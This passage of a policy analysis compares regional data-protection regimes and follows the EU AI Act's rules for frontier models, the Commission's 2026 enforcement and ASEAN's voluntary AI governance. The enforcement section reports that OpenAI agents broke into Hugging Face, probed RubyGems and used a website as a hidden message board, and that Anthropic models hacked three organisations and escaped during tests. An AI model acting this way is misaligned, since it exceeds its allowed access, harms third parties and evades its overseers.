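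| Asia-Pacific | Cross-Border Privacy Rules, a certificate for firms | Agreed 2011, global version open since June 2025 | Nine economies, roughly a hundred firms |
| GCC | No common instrument | National laws from 2016 onwards | Five of six members have a general law |

The Malabo Convention covers electronic commerce and cybercrime as well as personal data. A state that ratifies it must pass a data protection law and set up an independent regulator. The convention bars transfers to countries outside the AU that lack adequate protection, a rule that clearly follows the European model, but puts no such condition on transfers to another AU member, even one with no privacy law. It has no body like the European Data Protection Board to settle disputes between regulators. The fifteen states that brought it into force include Senegal, Ghana, Rwanda and Zambia, but not Nigeria, South Africa, Egypt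 or Kenya, which have some of Africa's largest digital markets. The convention therefore does little to help a company decide where to offer its services.

Many African governments passed privacy laws without waiting for the convention that was supposed to guide national legislation. More than 35 now have such a law.

ASEAN's clauses are ready-made contract terms for a company in one member state that sends data to a company in another. One set is for a company that hires another to process data for it, and a second is for two companies that each use the data for their own purposes. The companies can alter the wording to suit local law. The sender and receiver promise to protect the data and report breaches, and either can sue if the other breaks these promises. No regulator has to approve anything, so the clauses work even between members with very different laws. The contracts are private,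 and nobody knows how many companies use them. ASEAN and the European Commission have published a guide comparing the clauses with the EU's, which saves some work for a company that needs both. ASEAN's new digital trade agreement also has data provisions.

Under the Cross-Border Privacy Rules, developed in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, a company asks an approved certifier to check its practices against about fifty requirements. A national regulator can act against a company that breaks its promises. The participants are Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. They have since moved the system into a separate global forum so that countries outside the region can join.

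Only around a hundred firms hold the Asia-Pacific certificate after more than a decade, while 2,800 joined the transatlantic framework in little over a year. The comparison is slightly unfair, because American firms can certify themselves for the transatlantic framework, while the Asia-Pacific certificate requires a paid outside review. But the bigger difference is probably the benefit to companies. The transatlantic framework lets firms receive European data without the contracts and legal assessments they would otherwise need. In most countries in the Asia-Pacific scheme, firms could already send data to one another without a certificate, so few had much reason to pay for one.

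The Gulf states have no regional data protection instrument. Qatar passed the region's first general law in 2016, followed by Bahrain in 2018, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in 2021, and Oman in 2022. Kuwait relies on rules from its telecoms regulator. The laws share many ideas, most of them recognisably European, but each has its own regulator and its own conditions for sending data abroad. The financial free zones in Dubai and Abu Dhabi also have their own laws, which are closer to the GDPR. A hospital group with branches in all six countries has to satisfy each regime separately, although the GCC's economic agreement aims at a common market.

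### Copying, and whether copies work

The Australian legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 76 countries with privacy laws in 2011 and 162 by early 2023. He also checked about thirty laws from outside Europe for ten features typical of European law, such as an independent regulator and limits on exporting data, and found around seven on average. That comparison predates the GDPR, which means much of the copying followed the EU's 1995 directive.

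A law's resemblance to EU rules does not prove that EU market power was the cause. Governments also borrowed from the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty, which any country may join, and from the OECD's 1980 guidelines. Some were responding to scandals at home. Since so few countries have received an adequacy decision, the prospect of one cannot explain most of the laws unless governments greatly overestimated their chances. Governments may have been just as attracted to a ready-made text that lawyers already knew.

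Passing a law is also much easier than enforcing one. Angola passed its law in 2011, but its regulator only started work in 2019. Brazil passed its law in 2018, and its regulator issued its first fine in July 2023, charging a small telemarketing company 14,400 reais (about $3,000). Some copied laws do lead to large fines. Nigeria's data protection commission fined Meta $32.8 million in 2025. Meta, which also faced other Nigerian penalties, warned that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the country, but it stayed and later settled with the commission. Nigeria has more than 200 million people and had not ratified the Malabo Convention, so its leverage came from its large national market rather than the continental treaty.

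Evidence on firms is mixed as well. Microsoft said in 2018 that it would extend the main GDPR rights to its customers worldwide. In the same year, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, which put them out of the GDPR's reach. Several large American newspapers blocked readers in Europe. Jens Frankenreiter studied the privacy policies of American online services and found that many limited their European protections to Europeans. But Christian Peukert and colleagues followed more than 100,000 websites and found that those aimed at audiences outside the EU also cut the number of outside technology companies they shared visitors' data with. Firms seem to spread the rules when a change costs little to make everywhere, and split their service when the rules would affect what they earn from each user.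 This is what the model predicts, but Bradford's example of Google as a company that could not split its data looks dated. She did warn that new technology might make splitting easier.

Critics have long suspected that Europe exports its standards for its own benefit. Bradford quotes Václav Klaus, then the Czech president, who saw such standards as disguised protection for high-cost producers against cheaper foreign labour. She accepts that European firms want foreign rivals to bear the same costs and calls this a compelling motive, but thinks the EU's influence is mainly an accidental by-product of building its single market. The evidence from data protection fits her view better than Klaus's. Europe had few large internet companies to protect, and Peukert and colleagues found that when websites dropped technology suppliers after the GDPR, Google lost the least and increased its market share.

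The complaint that copying European data protection law burdens poorer states has some merit. Such a law needs an independent regulator with lawyers, engineers and money for court cases. A government short of these must either take them from other work or leave the law unenforced, in which case honest local firms still pay to comply while careless ones ignore it. A bloc could reduce this burden by sharing one regulator among several small states. The African Union (AU) could have arranged this in its Malabo Convention, but the convention requires each member that joins to set up its own.

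### How far this reaches AI

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applied Bradford's conditions to the draft AI Act. It tentatively predicted that firms and governments outside Europe would adopt parts of the law, and that large American companies selling what the Act calls high-risk systems would be the most likely to do so. The paper predates the Act's duties for general-purpose models, so its forecast fits AI inside products such as medical devices better than frontier models.

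Leaving the EU market is more attractive for developers of frontier models than it was for website operators. A social network is worth more when people in different countries can reach one another, so cutting off Europe damages the service for everyone else. Its data is also hard to separate by region, since a conversation between a user in Lyon and a user in Lagos mixes European and Nigerian data. A chatbot answers each user separately, so its developer can switch it off in the EU without affecting customers elsewhere, and loses only its European income.

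The developer could also delay its release in the bloc instead of leaving for good. In the model, a three-month delay costs a quarter of €500 million, or €125 million. If complying by launch day would cost €200 million but complying three months later would cost only €50 million, the delay saves €25 million. Meta did something like this with its social network Threads, which opened in about 100 countries in July 2023 and reached the EU that December. AI companies have also released some products late in Europe.

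If a developer stays in the market, whether a rule spreads beyond it depends on what the rule regulates. A frontier developer is very unlikely to train a second model for Europe, so a duty to run safety tests on the model before release, or to secure its weights against theft, would benefit users everywhere. Labels, blocked topics and bans on particular uses apply to the product, so a developer can switch them on by country. Much of what matters for catastrophic risk concerns the model itself, which is encouraging for a bloc with a large market. It is less encouraging for ASEAN, the AU or the GCC, where a developer would find it cheaper to lose the income than to change how it trains and tests.

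The adequacy system has no obvious counterpart in AI. Other countries aligned their laws partly because their companies wanted to receive European data, but none of the blocs holds anything that the American and Chinese governments need in the same way. Europe might offer a smaller reward by accepting another country's safety tests, so that developers would not have to repeat them. The transatlantic rulings suggest that basing such a deal on an executive order would be risky.

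The delays would also do more harm in AI, because developers replace their models so quickly. This is a good reason not to copy the one-stop shop. The AI Act makes the Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose models, instead of the country where the developer has its office.

Withdrawal from a market also protects people less in AI safety than in data protection. When an American newspaper blocks European readers, it stops collecting their data, so they lose the articles but keep their privacy. If a developer withholds a model from Europe, however, criminals elsewhere can still use it to attack a hospital in Munich.

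## Direct supervision of frontier developers by the European Union

A model can harm Europeans even if its developer never sells in Europe, so the EU gains more from developers who stay in its market and follow its rules than from those who leave. To keep the strongest models under those rules, it supervises their developers directly. Every provider of a general-purpose model answers to the European Commission rather than to a lead national regulator, as it would in data protection. The Commission acts through its AI Office and has been able to punish developers since 2 August 2026, a power no other bloc has.

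### Which models the rules cover

The AI Act sets some duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for models that pose systemic risk. The category depends mainly on the amount of computation used in training. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The Act presumes systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times as many. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips would pass the lower threshold in about seven hours and the upper one in about 29 days. Almost any commercial language model is over the lower threshold, but only developers who can run thousands of chips for weeks cross the upper one.

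A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the upper threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. The developer can argue that its model lacks the abilities that make the leading models dangerous, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also place a smaller model in the systemic-risk category because of its abilities or its number of users. It says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. This partly makes up for a weakness of the computation test, which ignores the tools that a developer connects to a model after training.

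The rules cover any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the model. A firm that adapts someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original, so most start-ups that fine-tune a model do not have these duties. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements, unless their models pose systemic risk.

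### Duties and the Code of Practice

Every provider must document its model, give the firms that build on it the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them, including by attacking them as a hostile user would, and reduce the risks they find. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model and the computers that hold it. Systemic risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

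The Act covers these duties in only a few sentences, and the details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to systemic-risk models. A developer that signs this chapter writes a safety framework stating what level of risk it will accept and what it will do as a model approaches that level. It then sends the AI Office a report on each new systemic-risk model, describing how it tested the model and why it is releasing it.

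The Code also sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay", which run from when a developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI all signed the Code, according to Tech Policy Press. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, arguing in 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list of signatories that the Commission published that August. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties, but they must show compliance in some other way and can expect more questions. For signatories, the Commission mainly checks whether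 they are keeping to the Code, and it may count adherence in their favour when it sets a fine.

The Code's main weakness is that each developer defines its own acceptable risk and does most of its own testing. The AI Office can tell a developer that its framework is too weak, but it has no common scale for comparing the levels of risk that different developers accept.

### From conversation to fine

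National authorities enforce most of the AI Act, but the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. The Commission also supervises products that a company builds on its own model. Its AI Office is therefore responsible for both ChatGPT and the OpenAI models it runs on, while a national authority would supervise a hospital chatbot that another firm built on one of those models.

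Enforcement normally starts with what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues", its preferred approach. The AI Office held these dialogues in the year between August 2025, when the duties on model developers took effect, and the start of the Commission's enforcement powers, and it intends to continue them. If dialogue is not enough, it can demand documents and information. A company that refuses can be fined for the refusal alone (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can then test the model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the AI Office and can warn it about a dangerous model.

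The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion | 3% |

The ceiling on fines is lower than in other EU digital laws. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares it with 4% of turnover under the GDPR and 6% under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. A firm with a turnover of €40 billion would risk fines of up to €1.6 billion under the GDPR and €2.4 billion under the Digital Services Act.

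Suppose this firm saves €200 million a year by ignoring the AI rules, as in the data protection example. The maximum fine would equal six years of savings, which should be enough to deter it. But a fine of 0.1% of turnover, roughly the share that Ireland took from Google over location data, would be €40 million, or less than three months of savings. The Commission will probably at least collect its fines sooner than Ireland does. In competition cases, companies that appeal against a Commission fine normally have to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee.

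Exclusion from the EU market could cost a developer more than a moderate fine. A developer that earns €500 million a year in the EU would lose that much for every year it was excluded. But exclusion would also hurt European businesses that depend on its model, so the threat is credible only in a serious case.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Before August 2026 the Commission could examine a model only if the developer agreed. That spring it wanted to examine Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that in May OpenAI was offering the Commission access to its latest model while the EU was still pressing Anthropic for access. Agence Europe reports that Anthropic did offer access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, noted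 that the AI Office could compel access once its full powers took effect.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that, according to Commission officials, OpenAI had told the Commission before going public, as had Anthropic, whose models had hacked three organisations during tests. Both accounts may be accurate, since a confidential report to the Commission would not necessarily reach members of Parliament.

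The Commission first used its new powers three weeks after receiving them. Accounts of the date vary between August and September, but Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August 2026. This is consistent with news reports on 26 August, in which Virkkunen said the Commission had sent the requests that week.

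Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that the European Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked more than 30 firms, especially those that had not published a summary of their training data, how they comply with copyright rules. It also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or an AI from stealing the model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It did not write to every provider because it was already in close contact with some.

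Incident reporting has been less consistent. OpenAI formally reported the Hugging Face break-in but not two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Independent researchers described the other in September, saying that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit.

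OpenAI could read the rule narrowly. Under the Act, a serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. Agents that probe a software library without success may cause none of these, though a safety regulator would want to know about the attempt. Medicines regulators avoid some of this problem by collecting reports of suspected side effects and then looking for patterns.

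On 9 October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). In November the Commission was seeking further details, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

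Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission said it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. Four months after its powers began, the Commission had asked many questions but had opened no formal case and fined nobody. This is still quick compared with the Google location case, which took eight years under data protection law.

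### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The two companies' best defence is probably that the Act does not apply. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disputed the Act's reach as soon as the October requests became public.

The Commission can reasonably answer that the Act requires providers to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, which under the Commission's guidelines starts at the main training run, long before release. The incidents could therefore count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to Bloomberg's sources. The Commission's case is also helped by the fact that one of the two OpenAI models that escaped was Sol, the company's flagship, which is hard to present as just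 a research object.

The EU would find it harder to supervise a model that is never released. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers may not have to report future ones. If the courts read the Act's research exemption broadly, a developer could use its most capable model internally for months, including for its own research, without having to report incidents to the EU. A model could escape its developer's control well before release, so the EU would be supervising only the later and perhaps safer part of the model's life. Closing this gap would take new legislation.

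### Staff, standards and postponements

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026). Virkkunen told Parliament that the AI safety unit had more than 40 people, out of more than 140 in the whole office. On either count, there is roughly one safety specialist for each company that received a request in August. If a thorough evaluation of one model took five people three months, a unit of 36 could complete about 28 a year if it did nothing else, but it also has to read safety frameworks, answer incident reports and prepare cases that large companies will fight in court. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency can call on more than 5,000 experts from national agencies. The EU was expanding the AI Office as enforcement began (Fortune, 2026).

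Member states have been slow to prepare for the parts of the Act that they enforce. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of the single contact point for their supervisory authorities, which was due by 2 August 2025, Yicai reports, citing a European Parliament briefing. The delay affects oversight of frontier models used in places such as hospitals and banks, because national authorities supervise most of those systems, but it does not stop the Commission from supervising frontier developers.

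Technical standards are late as well. Under the Act, a company is presumed to comply with a legal duty if it follows a harmonised European standard, a technical specification that the Commission has formally recognised. The European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline, which left companies without detailed specifications for the systems the Act calls high-risk, such as those that sort job applications, mark exams, score creditworthiness or control safety functions in machines. The EU responded in 2026 with the AI Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act and postpones the high-risk rules.

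| Part of the Act | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers over those providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material | None, added in 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
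| Compliance of general-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The rules for frontier models have stayed on schedule, while the rules for uses of AI have been delayed by 12 to 16 months. The one remaining gap for models is that developers have until August 2027 to make those released before August 2025 comply, but they replace models so often that few people will still be using the old ones by then.

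### Influence outside Europe

For frontier AI, the EU most clearly meets two of Bradford's conditions for its rules to spread abroad. It has a large market and it prefers strict rules. Its ability to enforce those rules with a unit of 36 people is less certain.

Companies have delayed or withheld several AI products in the EU. Google opened its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries in May 2023 but reached the EU only in July, after the Irish data regulator raised questions. In September 2024 Meta barred people and firms based in the EU from using the image-reading versions of its open-weight Llama 3.2. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 and brought it to the EU in February 2025. These cases show that companies can easily split a product by region, but they are weak evidence about the AI Act itself. All three came before the Act's duties for model providers applied, and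 the companies were mostly worried about privacy law or rules they could not yet predict. Mythos is not good evidence either, because Anthropic at first limited it to selected organisations everywhere. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic answered the Commission's questions instead of withdrawing.

The Code's safety duties mostly concern the model itself, so their effects should reach users everywhere. It is hard to say how much of this comes from the EU, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the Code existed. The EU may mainly be holding companies to what they had already promised, which is still useful when competition gives them a reason to do less.

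Foreign legislatures have been selective in following the EU's approach. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, places extra duties on "high-impact" systems, a category much like the EU's high-risk one, but caps fines at 30 million won, or about €18,000. In December 2024, Brazil's Senate approved a bill with risk categories. Japan instead passed a law in 2025 that promotes AI and has no penalties. Canada's bill, which also focused on high-impact systems, lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended parliament.

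California's law on frontier AI comes closest to the EU's rules for AI models. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law grew out of a debate in California and developers' voluntary commitments, so it parallels the EU's rules more than it copies them.

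Most companies outside Europe are more likely to encounter EU rules in a contract than through a foreign legislature. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (Okoro and Radeljić, 2026) examines how the Act affects organisations in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt by analysing legal texts and policy documents and applying the same business scenarios to each country.

The EU AI Act may affect African companies in four ways. A company may fall under the Act directly, for instance if a European lender relies on a credit score that the company produced in Lagos. A European customer may write the Act's requirements into a contract. Companies may in practice need evidence of good AI governance to win European business. Investors or local supervisors may ask questions even where the Act does not clearly apply. A contract can require more than the law does, because a bank in the EU may ask its supplier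 for test results, logs and help with incidents to satisfy its own regulators.

The four countries already have data protection, banking and cybersecurity rules that help with this, but companies cannot use them to determine whether they count as providers under the Act or whether their systems are high-risk. The Act also does not define in detail when someone "uses" an AI system's output in the EU. For example, a fraud alert that an analyst in Nairobi sends to an EU operations centre might count. Smaller firms depend on documents that their suppliers may refuse to share, so they can fail a European customer's checks even if they have done nothing wrong.

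The study shows how the Act can reach African firms, but it did not survey firms to find out how many have changed their practices. It also treats the high-risk rules as applying from August 2026, although the AI Omnibus had already postponed the rules for credit scoring to December 2027. Its main scenarios all concern uses of AI such as lending and recruitment. None of them gives an African government influence over how frontier models are trained or tested, which matters more for safety.

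### Enforcement against competitiveness

Uuk describes an open letter in which three AI policy organisations, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urge EU leaders to enforce the frontier rules in full. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. They want the Commission to follow its information requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They note that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask for the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Euratom's inspectors already check operators' claims about plutonium, but the AI Office cannot yet check developers' claims as thoroughly.

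Industry has pushed the other way for some time. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, among them Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act, arguing that unclear and overlapping rules would stop Europe from competing. In September 2026, as governments looked into the hacking incidents, leading companies including Google DeepMind and Anthropic pressed for industry-led safety standards, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. Developers know more about their models than the AI Office does, but standards they write for themselves would add little to the Code, which already leaves much to them.

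The competitiveness argument is stronger against the high-risk rules than against the frontier rules. Under the high-risk rules, a European company that makes recruitment software or medical devices, possibly a small one, has to pay for documentation and testing. The systemic-risk duties fall on a handful of rich companies, nearly all of them American. Mistral AI has these duties too, but it signed the Code. The AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, which European industry had complained about most, and left the frontier rules alone.

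That choice creates a diplomatic problem because it makes the EU look tougher on American companies than on its own. Tech Policy Press reports that the Trump administration was already criticising the EU's digital rules, and that the Commission drew more criticism when it fined Google €890 million under a separate competition law. The safety argument for the frontier rules applies wherever developers are based, but the Commission will find it easier to defend a fine on OpenAI if it is equally strict with Mistral AI.

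Dependence on American models is the harder problem for those who want full enforcement. In May 2026 the main groups in the European Parliament warned about relying on foreign models such as Mythos and called for investment in European ones, according to Agence Europe. Europe's cybersecurity agency wants access to the strongest models to find flaws before attackers do, while the AI Office may have to penalise the companies that supply them. Banning such a model could leave European hospitals and banks with weaker defences and would not affect attackers outside Europe. The Commission can fine a developer without cutting Europe off from its models, and it can order specific changes, such as stronger isolation of test environments. Developers would have little reason to leave the EU over such an order, since they need better isolation anyway after the summer's incidents.

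## Voluntary guides, a safety network and a digital trade agreement in ASEAN

The European Commission can order a developer to isolate its test environments better. No ASEAN body has that power, and this is unlikely to change soon because the members decide by consensus. ASEAN coordinates through voluntary guidance that officials from the member states agree on. Each government adapts the guidance to national law or chooses not to use it, and a shared body is meant to supply training and expertise to members that lack them. ASEAN's contract clauses for data transfers and its joint reviews of medicines work in a similar way.

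Suppose ASEAN put the 15-day incident-reporting rule into a guide. Singapore might build a reporting form into its testing software within months, Vietnam might turn the rule into a decree with penalties, and Laos might do nothing until someone had trained its officials. Developers would face different rules in each country, but the governments would share a definition of "incident" and could compare reports, and Laos would have a text to start from. The guide would have no effect if no government took it up.

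### The guides of 2024 and 2025

ASEAN's digital ministers adopted the Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. In *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit*, ASEAN's Secretary-General calls it a "baseline standard" for the region (Kao, 2025). The guide is for organisations that design, develop or deploy AI for commercial, non-military purposes, so its typical reader works at a bank or an online shop rather than a frontier developer.

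The guide opens with seven principles: transparency, fairness, security and safety, human-centricity, privacy, accountability, and robustness. These commit a firm to very little, but the procedure that follows is more useful. The guide recommends that a firm make named people responsible for its AI, decide how far humans must be involved in each decision, manage the data and the model throughout their life, and tell customers when it uses AI and how to complain. The level of human involvement depends on how likely the system is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. A shop could let software recommend shoes without supervision, but a hospital should leave the diagnosis to a doctor. The guide also includes a template for assessing risks.

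In January 2025 the ministers approved an expanded edition for generative AI and a Responsible AI Roadmap for governments. The expanded edition covers nine subjects. On those closest to safety, it recommends that companies that build a model and those that adapt it agree in advance on who is responsible for what. It also recommends that developers disclose safety information in a standard format, like a food label, let outsiders test their models, report incidents and mark AI-generated content.

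The EU's Code of Practice covers many of the same topics. Unlike the Code, the ASEAN edition sets no deadlines for incident reports, and ASEAN has no office to receive them.

Both texts follow Singapore's guidance closely. The four steps of the 2024 guide come from Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework of 2019, and the nine subjects match the generative AI framework that Singapore published in May 2024. ASEAN also circulated a draft in 2023 to companies including Meta, IBM and Google, while EU officials were encouraging Asian governments to adopt binding rules.

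There is little evidence that firms use either guide. The case studies in the 2024 guide, including one on the Indonesian ride-hailing firm Gojek, describe what organisations were already doing. ASEAN does not appear to have published a count of firms that follow the guides. It could easily improve on this by keeping a public list of companies that commit to them, as the Commission does for the Code, so that users and journalists could at least hold those companies to their promises.

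### What members did with the guidance

The ASEAN guide's influence is clearest in Brunei, one of the bloc's smallest members, whose national guide on AI governance follows it closely. The regional guide was useful because it saved a government with few specialists the work of drafting one from scratch.

Malaysia's case is less clear. Its national guidelines of September 2024 also have seven principles, most of which overlap with ASEAN's, but those principles were already in Malaysia's AI roadmap for 2021 to 2025. The government has since wanted to go further than guidance, and in late 2025 the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said that an AI governance bill would be ready for the cabinet by June 2026.

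Vietnam went furthest. Its National Assembly passed a binding AI law in December 2025, which took effect on 1 March 2026. Providers classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk and notify the government of any that are high or medium risk. High-risk systems must pass a compliance assessment, and companies must report serious incidents. Systems already in use have a year to comply, or 18 months in health, education and finance. The law's structure resembles that of the EU's AI Act, though with lighter duties. None of it comes from the ASEAN guide, which has no legal risk classes.

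Singapore has kept its general AI rules voluntary. It offers firms the AI Verify toolkit and published a framework for AI agents in January 2026. Its binding rules cover particular harms, such as deepfakes of election candidates. Since the ASEAN guides came largely from Singapore, they could hardly have changed its policy.

Members also differ in how ready they are to make AI policy. ERIA's *Harnessing AI for ASEAN's Future*, a brief from a research institute in Jakarta, described the region's approach as fragmented when only six members had an AI strategy. OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era* finds that recent AI frameworks have brought significant progress, but that there are large disparities between members.

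ASEAN mattered little when governments wanted quick results in a crisis in January 2026. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok within about a week of one another, each under its own law, and restored access within weeks after the company promised safeguards. ASEAN's digital ministers were meeting in Hanoi at the time, but the declaration they adopted on 16 January, ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), does not mention Grok or deepfakes. The three governments got a foreign developer to change its product without a common rule, though a joint ban would have been harder for the company to wait out.

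### The AI Safety Network

The shared body in this system is the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE). Malaysia proposed it, and ASEAN leaders adopted the declaration creating it at their summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. CADE Project's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, written for civil society groups, gives the fullest account of the declaration. The network will share knowledge, coordinate research, encourage cooperation between disciplines and help governments develop national and regional safeguards. It is voluntary and non-binding, and has no power to test a model without the developer's consent or to demand documents. Companies, universities and civil society groups can take part.

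The network also ranks below ASEAN's existing Working Group on AI Governance. Under the Hanoi declaration, the working group leads the effort to harmonise policy, and the network is one of several "supporting mechanisms". That could work well, since officials in the working group can carry technical advice back to their ministries. But a finding by the network's experts has to pass through representatives of eleven governments before it becomes ASEAN guidance.

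The leaders left ministers to settle how the network would operate and to find lasting funding, and Malaysia was to bring the ministers a formal proposal. The ministers endorsed the leaders' declaration in January 2026, and the secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). Gobind's statement on the decision did not include a budget, staff numbers or an opening date. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) had reported that work would begin in 2026.

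By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the network had a budget, a director or any finished work. It may be doing more than it has announced, and new bodies often start slowly. The African Medicines Agency took six years to go from treaty to operation. But a delay anywhere near that long would be too long for a network dealing with a technology that changes every few months.

An office of ten people, at $100,000 each including overheads, would cost only $1 million a year, or about $91,000 for each member if all eleven paid equally. Singapore has promised up to $10.1 million over ten years, or about $1 million a year, to host a similar body, the ASEAN Regional CERT. This computer emergency response team opened in October 2024 and helps national teams share information about cyberattacks. Malaysia could do the same for the AI network. Testing frontier models would cost far more,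 and ten people could not do much of it, so it would be wiser for the network to begin with training and with tests in the region's languages.

Singapore has already tried the second of these. In late 2024 its media regulator had people from nine Asian countries, five of them ASEAN members, try to get culturally biased answers from four language models, in English and in their own languages. ASEAN did not organise the exercise. The network could repeat it every year with all eleven ASEAN members, and most developers would probably cooperate, because the results would help them and carry no penalty.

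### The Digital Economy Framework Agreement

ASEAN does write binding rules on trade. Ministers signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in Manila on 14 November 2026. It is the group's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy, with common rules on digital trade, data flows, electronic payments, cybersecurity and AI (Cepeda 2026, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*). Its main purpose is growth. Policymakers hope it will help lift the region's digital economy to $2 trillion by 2030, about twice the level expected on current trends (Ranosa-Joshi 2026, *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*).

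A binding agreement can still contain weak duties, and the AI provisions seem to be an example. A company can tell whether a government has met a duty to allow electronic signatures, but a government can meet a duty to cooperate on AI by sending an official to a meeting. Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, found in *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2025) that the AI provisions set up cooperation and the sharing of good practice "but lack binding obligations". JETRO expected work on AI to focus on training officials, because most members had no AI laws to align. ASEAN's (2026) summary of what the agreement covers mentions AI only as an example of an emerging technology.

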